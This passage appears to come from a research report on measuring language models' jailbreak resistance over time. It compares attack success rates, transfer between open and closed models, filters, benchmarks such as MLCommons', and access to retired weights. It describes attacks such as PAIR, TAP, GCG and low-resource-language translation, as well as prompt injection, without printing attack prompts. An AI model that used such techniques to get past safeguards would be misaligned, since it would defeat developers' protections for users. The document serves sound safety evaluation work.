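| Qwen2.5 32B | 30.6% | 90.0% | 80.0% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 13.7% | 89.4% | 84.4% | 76.9% |
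| Qwen1.5 72B | 78.1% | 91.2% | 65.2% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2 72B | 31.2% | 83.1% | 84.4% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 8.1% | 76.2% | 85.1% | 79.4% |

The baseline answer rate fell with every new version at every size, but attack success rates did not fall consistently. Between Qwen1.5 7B and Qwen3 8B, the baseline dropped by 66 points, while no attack's success rate changed by more than about 2 points. At 72B, PAIR and TAP succeeded considerably more often against Qwen2.5 than against Qwen1.5, and GPTFuzz succeeded less often.

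Alibaba made its newer models refuse the questions much more often when they were asked without an attack, which matters for ordinary users. But anyone willing to run an automated attack could still get answers to most of them. A team that tested only without attacks would have reported great progress.

### Why base models make a poor starting point

Meta never released a chat version of Llama 1, so a comparison that starts there has to use a base model. PAIR succeeded on 75.8% of questions for Llama 1 7B and on 56.9% for Llama 2 7B Chat. The 19-point drop may reflect refusal training as well as the change of version, because Meta trained only the Llama 2 chat model to refuse.

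The base models' baseline answer rates are all below 5%, but this is almost certainly not a sign of strong safety, because a base model has no particular training to refuse. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, repeat the prompt or drift off the subject. The judge's instructions count a reply as a success only if it gives the requested information, so all of these are scored as refusals.

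By these scores, Llama 2 7B resisted PAIR far better as a base model (11.2%) than after Meta had trained it for chat and safety (56.9%). For Llama 3 70B, the order is reversed, at 81.9% for the base model and 50.0% for the chat model. The reversal is more likely to come from differences in the base models' capability than from opposite effects of safety training. The Llama 2 7B base model probably often failed to give usable answers, while the Llama 3 70B base model was capable enough to continue a jailbreak prompt with one.

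Researchers could check this by reading a sample of the failed replies and sorting them into refusals and irrelevant text. They could also ask the base models harmless questions in the same format. If a model answers few of those, its low attack success rate is weak evidence of safety.

### Using an open model in place of a closed one

A team that needs a missing result for GPT-3.5, which OpenAI has shut down, might test an open-weight model from the same year instead. Chu and colleagues tested both kinds of model while GPT-3.5 was still available, so their results provide a check on how well this works. They used nine attacks to generate jailbreak prompts on Vicuna, an open-weight chat model, and sent the same prompts to seven other models.

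The first two rows of this table give their published averages for five of the models. The last two rows give averages over the five attacks they also ran directly against every model.

| Test | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Llama 3.1 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 31% | 39% | 39% | 44% | 38% |
| Nine attacks, prompts from Vicuna | 28% | 28% | 28% | 55% | 44% |
| Five attacks, prompts from Vicuna | 24% | 29% | 28% | 62% | 54% |
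| Same five attacks, developed on each model | 53% | 49% | 39% | 82% | 69% |

Llama 2 and the GPT-3.5 snapshot that Chu and colleagues probably tested both date from the summer of 2023, but the average success rate of the nine attacks differs by 27 points between them. The average is the same for all three Llama versions, which were released over about a year. In this test, the developer therefore mattered much more than the version.

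An error of that size could reverse a conclusion. If a 2026 model scored 40% on these prompts, it would be 15 points harder to jailbreak than GPT-3.5, but a team that used Llama 2 in place of GPT-3.5 would report the newer model as 12 points easier to jailbreak.

The last row shows a different problem. The Llama models show no progress against prompts from Vicuna, but the ASR falls from 53% to 39% with attacks developed on each model. A single attack, LAA, accounts for about two thirds of the drop between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, so this is not strong evidence of a general improvement. Still, a flat result with prompts from another model can hide a real change.

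ChatGLM3, another open-weight model in the study, had an ASR of 58% and would have been a better substitute for GPT-3.5 on average. But GPTFuzz prompts succeeded 76% of the time on ChatGLM3 and 41% on GPT-3.5, so the averages are close partly because differences on individual attacks cancel out. A researcher would also have needed GPT-3.5 results to know to choose ChatGLM3.

### Newer evidence on open and closed models

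Several later studies measure transfer, or how often prompts that work on one model also work on another. Two models can have equal attack success rates even if few prompts transfer between them. If transfer varies widely, an open model is unlikely to be a reliable guide to a closed one.

The share of jailbreak prompts that transfer from an open-weight model to a closed one varies widely. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) covers seven attacks that generated prompts on the open-weight model Qwen3-8B. Prompts that succeeded there were then tried on two closed models. Depending on the attack, between 2.0% and 64.0% worked on OpenAI's o4-mini and between 2.7% and 71.3% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, so no single conversion factor can turn a result on Qwen3-8B into one for o4-mini.

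GCG, an attack that adds a string of characters to the request, has the lowest figures. Its prompts used to transfer much better. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which GCG prompts made on open models succeeded over 85% of the time on GPT-3.5 and over 45% on GPT-4 and Claude 1. Chu and colleagues later measured 44% on GPT-3.5, no higher than its baseline. These studies used different questions and source models, so the decline isn't a clean measure of progress, but a transfer rate measured in 2023 is a poor guide to later models.

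The two closed models in the Qwen3-8B experiment had results within nine points of each other for every attack, even though they come from different developers. *How to Trick Your AI TA* (2025), which tested jailbreaks against models that grade students' code, found a sharp split between closed models. GPT-4.1 mini was the easiest to jailbreak, while Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most types of attack better. Open models fell in between and were more alike. So the differences between developers also depend on the task.

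Choosing an open model from the same developer probably helps. *New Wide-Net-Casting Jailbreak Attacks Risk Large Models* (2026) paired closed models that accept images with open ones. It matched Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Max and Zhipu's GLM-4V-Plus with open models from the same companies, and GPT-4o with an unrelated open model. Attacks transferred better with these pairings than with random ones, but the result doesn't isolate the effect of sharing a developer because it includes the GPT-4o pairing.

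*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* reports that, across 380 ordered pairs of 20 open models, jailbreaks transferred better between models with similar internal representations, and the most similar pairs never had weak transfer. Outsiders can't inspect the internals of a closed model, but they can compare its replies with those of other models. Gao and colleagues did this for 13 models, including five from OpenAI, and found that models from one family wrote more similar text than models of the same size. Nobody has yet shown that similar replies predict similar jailbreak resistance. If they did, researchers could use replies saved from a closed model to help choose its substitute after a shutdown.

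### Attacks that need a more capable model

Some jailbreaks work only on models that are capable enough to understand them. When Chu and colleagues translated questions into Zulu, the attack success rate was 79% on GPT-3.5 and 76% on GPT-4, but only 8% on Llama 2. It rose to 14% on Llama 3 and 21% on Llama 3.1, even as many other attacks became less effective. Llama 2 was harder to jailbreak in Zulu than its successors, probably because it understood less of the language.

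Tests on an archive made up mostly of small models would underestimate how well attacks that depend on a model's abilities worked on the leading closed models of the same year. Researchers tend to pick models they can afford to run, and all seven models in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* have 13 billion parameters or fewer. Before using a small model in place of a closed one, a team should check that it can do the harmless version of the task, such as answering an ordinary question in Zulu.

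### What remains on the developer's servers

A checkpoint does not include the developer's filters, routing, hidden instructions or account monitoring. Chu and colleagues' tests of eight added defences suggest how much filters alone can matter. Across their target models, the hand-written jailbreak AIM succeeded on an average of 57% of questions without the defences and on none with all eight in place. PAIR's average success rate fell from 61% to 17%, and TAP's fell from 64% to 19%.

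Even if OpenAI published the weights of GPT-4 tomorrow, tests on them could greatly overstate how easily people jailbroke the product.

Researchers can build a fully open system by adding open filters to an open model. Meta's Prompt-Guard, one of the eight defences, is a small open-weight model for detecting jailbreak text. It cut the GPTFuzz attack's average success rate from 55% to 1%, but left the PAIR attack at 53% and the TAP attack at 59%. GPT-3.5's results from November 2023 showed a similar pattern, which could have come from a filter of this kind, though training could also explain it.

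Account monitoring is harder to reproduce. A developer can suspend someone who keeps sending forbidden requests, while a checkpoint can be queried indefinitely. If an attack works on 1% of tries and the developer suspends the account after 20, the attacker has an 18% chance of at least one success. With 10,000 tries on a checkpoint, success is practically certain. A test that allows very many tries therefore measures the weakness of the weights, but is a poor measure of the risk from users of a monitored service.

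### Weights of models that a developer once served

The best substitute for a closed model is its own weights, if the developer publishes them, as xAI did in August 2025. The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* reports that Elon Musk announced the release as Grok 2.5, while the files on Hugging Face are labeled Grok 2. Musk described it as the company's best model of the previous year, according to Jiang's *Elon Musk’s xAI joins open-source AI race against China*.

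The release of Grok 2's weights lets outsiders run any later attack on a model that xAI offered commercially in 2024. Timm and colleagues found uneven progress between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, and a team could extend that comparison back to Grok 2, at least for the weights. The published files alone don't show which version xAI was serving on a given date. Anyone who saved enough replies from the old service could use the statistical tests for model changes to compare them with new replies from the checkpoint.

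Few groups will find it easy to run Grok 2.5 from its released weights. According to Techzine's *xAI makes Grok 2.5 open source*, the release is 42 files totalling about 500 GB, and running it requires the inference program SGLang and eight graphics processors with at least 40 GB of memory each. Eight 40 GB processors have 320 GB in total, less than the size of the files, so a team with the minimum hardware would presumably have to compress the weights. Its results might then differ slightly from those of the served model.

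The European Open Source AI Index's *Grok 2* entry lists the weights of the finished model but no base model or training code. For jailbreak tests, the finished model matters more than the base model, because its training included whatever xAI did to make it refuse. Grok 1 is less useful because xAI released it in March 2024 as a raw base model, according to TechEBlog's *xAI Grok 2.5 Open-Source Model Hugging Face*, so its refusals can't substitute for those of the chatbot people used.

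xAI's licence allows research and requires anyone who redistributes the model to credit the company. A library or university could therefore keep a copy in case the original disappears. The licence also forbids using Grok 2 to train other large models, which might rule out some experiments on defences.

Musk promised that xAI would release Grok 3's weights about six months after Grok 2.5's. TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) reports that he confirmed the plan in February 2026, a year after xAI introduced Grok 3. Researchers need the weights themselves to run tests, so they should check that the weights are available before designing a study around them.

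OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models were new when it released them, so they can't replace GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 in comparisons of jailbreak resistance over time.

### The misuse objection

Publishing retired weights gives attackers the same freedom as researchers. Attackers can make unlimited jailbreak attempts with no filter or monitoring, and they can fine-tune the model to stop refusing. The developer can't undo the release if someone later finds a dangerous use for the model.

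Old weights could also help people attack newer models. If jailbreaks transfer better between similar models, the weights of a retired Claude or GPT model might be unusually useful for developing attacks on its successors. This risk exists even if the old model is too weak to be dangerous itself. Its size depends on how closely the successors resemble the old model, which outsiders can't measure.

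The usual reply is that releasing a retired model would add little to what people can already download. This is convincing for the oldest models. Qwen3 32B answered between 77% and 89% of forbidden questions under the attacks that Liu and colleagues ran, and it is very probably more capable than GPT-3.5. Someone looking for a compliant model would have little reason to choose GPT-3.5, while its release would give researchers back a model that appears in hundreds of papers.

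The reply is much weaker for a model that was recently among the most capable in the world. A developer that put strict classifiers in front of such a model can hardly publish its weights without those classifiers a year later, unless open models have caught up. For those models, supervised access to weights the developer keeps would be less risky than publishing them.

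## Study designs that work around changed and missing models

Developers are unlikely to publish the weights of their most capable closed models, so outside researchers have to collect what they need before a shutdown or persuade the developer to run the old model afterwards. The table lists which combinations of attack and model each design can test.

| Design | What it can fill | What it assumes |
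|---|---|---|
| Side-by-side test before a shutdown | Attacks known by then, on the old model | The old model hasn't changed since release |
| Chain of overlapping tests | An estimate for new attacks on a retired model | Two models differ by the same ratio under any attack |
| Re-graded replies | Old attacks on the old model, with a new judge | Someone saved the full replies |
| Versioned benchmark | The same attacks on every system tested | Each system stays as it was when tested |
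| Re-test by the developer | New attacks on the old model | The developer runs the original version and reports everything |
| Structured access | New attacks on the old model, run by outsiders | The developer keeps the model working and admits its critics |

### Testing while both models are available

Developers usually release a new model months before they retire the old one. In that period researchers can run every known attack on both.

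Repeating the test at the start and end of the overlap helps separate changes in the models from changes around them. Suppose that over six months an attack's success rate falls from 60% to 45% on the old model and from 40% to 25% on the new one. Both rates have fallen by 15 points, so the developer may well have put a new filter in front of both models. If only the new model's rate had fallen, a patch to that model would be more likely, and the first round's results would better reflect the two models as released. It also helps to alternate requests between the models within each round, so that a change halfway through affects both.

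For adaptive attacks, the team should save the whole search, including failed prompts, so that others can later calculate what the success rate would have been with a smaller budget. It also makes sense to run more attacks than the current paper needs, because nobody can repeat the test after the model is shut down.

### Linking overlaps into a longer series

Many models lasted only 12 to 14 months, so a comparison over three or four years usually has to join several overlaps. In an invented example, models A, B and C, released in that order, have the same developer and judge, but A shuts down before anyone has written the second set of attacks.

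| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attack set 1** | 80% | 40% | not tested |
| **Attack set 2** | missing | 60% | 30% |

On set 1, B's attack success rate (ASR) is half of A's. On set 2, C's is half of B's. Multiplying the two ratios gives

(40 / 80) × (30 / 60) = 0.25

so C appears to have a quarter of A's rate. Now suppose that set 2 would have succeeded 65% of the time on A. The true ratio on set 2 is then 30/65, or 0.46, and the chain has made the improvement look much larger than it was.

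The failed assumption was that the ratio between A and B is the same for both attack sets. It was 0.5 on set 1 but would have been 60/65, or 0.92, on set 2. This could easily happen if set 1 was public while B's developer was training B. B would then have learned to refuse those attacks without becoming much harder to jailbreak in general.

In this example, B's rate cannot always be half of A's, because set 2 would then succeed on A 120% of the time. Using odds (successes divided by failures) avoids impossible results. On set 1, A's odds are 4 and B's are 0.67, a ratio of 6. Applying that ratio to B's odds of 1.5 on set 2 gives A odds of 9, or a success rate of 90%. C's rate would then be a third of A's, which is closer to the correct ratio of 0.46 but still too low, because the odds ratio between A and B also differs between the two sets.

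A larger sample would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. With 160 independent requests in each of the four tested cells, the 95% interval around the chained ratio already excludes the true value, running from about 0.18 to 0.35.

The errors can also build up in one direction. Suppose five links connect six successive models that are all equally easy to jailbreak, but each link shows a 20% fall in ASR because developers had trained against the public attacks. The newest model would appear to have about a third of the first model's ASR (0.8⁵ = 0.33).

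The best remedy is to shorten the chain of comparisons. If A is still available when set 2 is ready, testing it on even 50 requests from that set would give a margin of error of about 13 points around 65%, enough to rule out the 90% that the odds method predicts. Unpublished or adaptive attacks reduce the bias from patching. Testing the same open-weight checkpoint in every round can show whether the attack sets have become stronger, though using it to link results between rounds requires the same assumption about ratios.

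Exam boards link different versions of a test with item response theory, a family of statistical models. The simplest one, applied to jailbreaks, is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = s − r

where p is the chance of success, s the strength of the attack and r the resistance of the model. It implies that two models have the same odds ratio under every attack, which is the assumption behind the calculation with odds. Researchers can look for attacks that break the pattern. An exam board would probably drop such a question as unfair, but in a jailbreak test it may be evidence that the developer patched that attack, so dropping it would hide part of what happened.

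The cost of a successful attack links results over time better than an ASR near zero or 100%. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak at $58 to more than $14,000, depending on the model. The higher figure is a lower bound because the search found no universal jailbreak on the two strongest models. Prices change from year to year, so a long series should report the number of attempts as well as the cost in dollars.

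### Re-grading stored replies

A team that has the full text of old replies can rescore them with a new judge. Suppose the 70% in the first invented grid came from a judge that counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a successful jailbreak, while the 40% for the 2026 model came from a stricter judge. If the stricter judge counts only 45% of the old replies as successful, the apparent fall shrinks from 30 points to 5.

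The public archive from Chen and colleagues contains replies from the four GPT snapshots they compared. Counting one reply per question from each snapshot, with and without the AIM jailbreak, it holds 800 replies to sensitive questions, which people could re-grade by hand in a few days. The graders shouldn't know which snapshot produced each reply. A team that uses a model as judge should check a sample from every snapshot by hand, because the judge's errors may depend on a snapshot's style.

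Re-grading can't test a new attack, because the archive contains only the model's replies to the old prompts. Anthropic ran into the same limit with a web-search test in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, where some correct answers came from unintended solutions, such as leaked answers. For one configuration, it marked three stored answers as wrong without re-running the test. For another, it blocked the leaks and re-ran 11 problems, and the model still solved eight. Marking all 11 as wrong would have lowered its score nearly four times as much as the re-run did, because the stored answers couldn't show what the model would do without the leaks.

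Saved jailbreak replies may contain harmful instructions, so a team can't always publish them. An archive with restricted access is a reasonable compromise. Maple and colleagues do not publish the attack prompts of the MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0, but MLCommons keeps the prompts, replies, human labels and scores for authorised auditors and researchers.

### The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark

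MLCommons is an independent organisation that develops benchmarks with companies, academics and civil society groups. Its jailbreak benchmark keeps the attacks, the way each system is run, and the grading the same within each version, so that results from that version are comparable.

Maple and colleagues chose 12 published attacks and later excluded one because their automated judge couldn't handle it. For each attack, they tried various configurations on three models (Gemma 2 9B, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 7B) and kept the configurations that succeeded most often. They then applied the attacks to 24 requests in each of 11 categories of harm. The three models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the prompts may suit models of that period best, and running them on later models could overstate progress.

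Each system receives every prompt in a new conversation, and the settings are the same for a plain request and its attacked version. An automated judge gives each reply two scores from 0 to 2, one for how far it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable and one for how much usable help it gives. In nine categories, a 2 on either score makes the reply unsafe. For privacy and sexual content, only the score for usable help counts. A reply that condemns a crime and then explains how to commit it is therefore unsafe.

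The main measure is the Resilience Gap:

Resilience Gap = share of safe replies to plain requests − share of safe replies under attack

A system can have a small gap between its rates of unsafe replies with and without attacks and still be unsafe. Averaged over the eight systems, attacks raised the rate of unsafe replies about violent crime from 1.56% to 16.67%, a gap of 15.11 points. For sexual content the rate fell from 20.31% to 17.67%, a gap of −2.64 points, yet replies under attack were unsafe slightly more often than for violent crime. A comparison of old and new models should report both rates beside the gap.

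The judge also missed 16.4% of the unsafe replies and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones in a sample labelled by people. In the formula from Chouldechova and colleagues, these figures give a TPR of 0.836 and an FPR of 0.379, so the measured rate could never fall below 37.9%, even for a perfectly safe system. But the benchmark's overall rate under attack was 18.65%, so the judge must have flagged a far smaller share of safe replies there than in the labelled sample, perhaps because the benchmark contained more plain refusals. The published error rates therefore can't be used to correct the results. The labels are uncertain too, since nine people graded 40 of the 859 replies and a single person graded the rest.

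Maple and colleagues use relative grades to offset some of this error. They divide a system's rate of unsafe replies by that of a reference model, the second-best of the smaller models on plain requests. A ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 is graded "Good", and one from 1.5 up to 3 is graded "Fair". The grade therefore depends on the reference. A system with 12% unsafe replies would get "Good" with a reference at 20%, but "Fair" if a later version of the test used a reference at 8%.

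MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* allow comparisons only between results from the same version and language of AILuminate, the general safety benchmark on which the jailbreak test builds. This rule prevents false comparisons but also ends the series of comparable results each time a new version appears. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* reports that 35 of 39 text models received a lower grade under attack in version 0.5 of the jailbreak benchmark. All eight systems in version 1.0 have open weights, so MLCommons could also run the version 0.5 test on them to see how much of the difference between the two versions' results comes from the test.

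Prompts may change more gradually in future. MLCommons (2026) plans to use item response theory to decide when an AILuminate prompt's measured performance has declined enough to replace it, for example when it no longer distinguishes one system from another. Keeping some old prompts in each new set would make it easier to link the sets.

A system can also change after MLCommons has tested it. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* defines the tested system as a fixed combination of model, filters and settings, and treats it as a different system after any change that affects how it turns a prompt into a reply. A published grade therefore stays correct for the tested system, even if nobody can use that system any more. Maple and colleagues give no procedure for re-testing a changed system or marking its grade as out of date. The messaging guidelines require people who quote an AILuminate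 grade to give the date they retrieved it, but that date could be months after the test.

This matters less in version 1.0 because it covers only open-weight models, though Maple and colleagues reached them through a host, and the Qwen2.5 entry is a compressed version. It will matter more when MLCommons adds closed services, as planned. Repeated tests of a closed service also send the secret prompts to its developer. This is one reason Maple and colleagues left such services out. Another is that the terms of service may forbid jailbreak tests.

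### Re-tests by developers

A developer can run this year's attacks on last year's model after outsiders have lost access to it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes such a test on three generations of models, GPT-5.5 Thinking, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI tried the same jailbreaks about biology, violence and cyberattacks on each model, with the filters it adds in its products removed. Astra refused at high rates, and the two older models refused less often.

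OpenAI must have run the older models again for this test, because the jailbreak section of its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from eight weeks earlier, has only a multi-turn test and no fixed-set figures to copy. Both cards state that results for earlier models come from recent or latest versions and may differ from those published at launch. OpenAI gave a similar warning in 2025, when its comparison models included o1.

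Re-running an older model is better than copying its earlier results because every model then faces the same attacks and judge. But "latest version" means that the GPT-5.5 result includes any changes OpenAI had made since the model's release. If those changes made the model harder to jailbreak, the table understates the progress since that release. OpenAI could avoid this ambiguity by reporting the launch version and the latest version in separate columns.

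A larger bias in the other direction favors Astra. OpenAI used attack programs to write the prompts and instructed them to jailbreak past GPT models. OpenAI says the two older models' lower refusal rates are expected for that reason. Half of the prompts came from a program that OpenAI had not used to produce Astra's training data, which makes Astra's result more convincing but doesn't make the test fair to the older models. OpenAI could create a second set of prompts meant to jailbreak Astra and run both sets on all three models.

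OpenAI's multi-turn test adapts to each model's replies, so it avoids much of this problem. A model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of a set number of attempts. If each independent attempt works 0.5% of the time on one model and 2% on another, their scores are close after one attempt (99.5% and 98%) but far apart after 100 (61% and 13%). Judge errors accumulate in the same way. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, a model that never gives harmful help still fails 63% of the time over 100 attempts.

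In July, OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol about as robust as GPT-5.5 on this kind of test, and in September it found Astra more robust than earlier models. It called the July results directional because it was still changing the test. It also warns readers in general not to compare scores across cards.

The GPT-5.6 card has a longer series of scores for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a search result. On the harder of two tests, the score rose from 0.423 for GPT-5.1 to 0.568 for GPT-5.2, 0.697 for GPT-5.4 and 0.910 for GPT-5.6 Sol, where 1 is best. The card gives no score for GPT-5.5. By September OpenAI had dropped both tests because recent models scored too close to the maximum, so the series stops before Astra. Retiring a test can therefore end a series even when the developer still has the models.

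OpenAI handled another change of test better when it added GPT-6 Sol and Luna to the Astra card. It had updated some of its alignment tests, so it also published Astra's results on the updated versions. Publishing earlier models' results on updated jailbreak tests would likewise keep those results comparable over time.

Anthropic's 2026 system cards also compare neighbouring models. Anthropic found that Opus 5 did as well as or better than Opus 4.8 across the company's safety tests for agents. It judged Sonnet 5 comparable to Sonnet 4.6 overall, after updating one multi-turn test suite to cover new kinds of attack. Readers using such a comparison should check that the older model's figure comes from the updated suite. If it was copied from the earlier card, any difference between the scores could come from the change of test as well as the change of model.

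Developers also choose which results to publish, and they benefit when the newest model looks safest, so outsiders need a way to check claims about retired models.

### Structured access for outside researchers

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) proposed that developers build "research APIs" to give trusted researchers the minimum access they need for safety work. Bucknall and Trager reviewed published research and interviewed AI researchers, and found that some had dropped projects because they couldn't get suitable access.

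Bucknall and Trager recommend that developers tell researchers which model they are using and keep each version stable and available after newer ones come out. Both practices would directly help comparisons over time. They also recommend giving researchers access to token probabilities, a choice of sampling methods and the ability to fine-tune the model.

Security is the main objection to deeper kinds of access. Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, and detailed outputs can help someone copy a model. Bucknall and Trager accept that a research API would need strong information security, and they would limit its features to sufficiently trusted researchers with relevant projects. The objection is much weaker for jailbreak comparisons, which mostly require sending prompts and reading replies, as any customer could do before the shutdown. It becomes stronger if researchers ask for the old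 model without its filters, because a successful jailbreak could then produce output that the product would have blocked.

The replies would be cheap. Sending 160 requests under ten attacks to six retired models, five times each, would produce 48,000 replies and cost about $2,900, assuming 1,000 tokens per reply and $60 per million tokens. Developers would spend far more on checking applicants and keeping old models in working order.

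Independence is harder to secure, since a developer that decides who gets access can turn away its critics. Researchers could instead send their prompts to the developer, which would run them and return every reply. They could publish a hash of the prompt file beforehand to prove that they hadn't changed it after seeing the results. They could also include some harmless prompts whose replies they had saved before the shutdown, and use the statistical tests for model changes to check that the developer had restored the right model. This works for fixed attacks, but an adaptive attack needs a live connection to the model.

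### What a jailbreak study should report

General guidance already covers part of what a study should report. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* summarises international advice to record the model, settings, prompts and scoring methods, and to track versions of the evaluation code. A study that may be compared with a later one should report the following.

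- The exact model name in the request, any version name or fingerprint in the reply, and whether the name is an alias.
- The date and time of every request. A publication date is no use for working out which snapshot answered.
- The company that hosted the model, the region, and whether the test used an API or an app. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better in its Claude app, where hidden instructions include safety rules, than through the API without a system prompt.
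- All settings, including system prompt, temperature, maximum length, reasoning effort and fallback to other models. In tests by the technology company Cisco, turning on reasoning lowered the ASR of multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast by 44.83 points.
- Every prompt and full reply, with blocks and errors marked separately from refusals. If they are too dangerous to publish, the team should say who keeps them and how other researchers can apply for access.
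- At least two complete runs on the same model, so that readers can see how much the score varies when nothing has changed.
- A baseline for detecting later changes: several replies to each of a fixed set of harmless and borderline prompts, collected on the same days as the jailbreak test.
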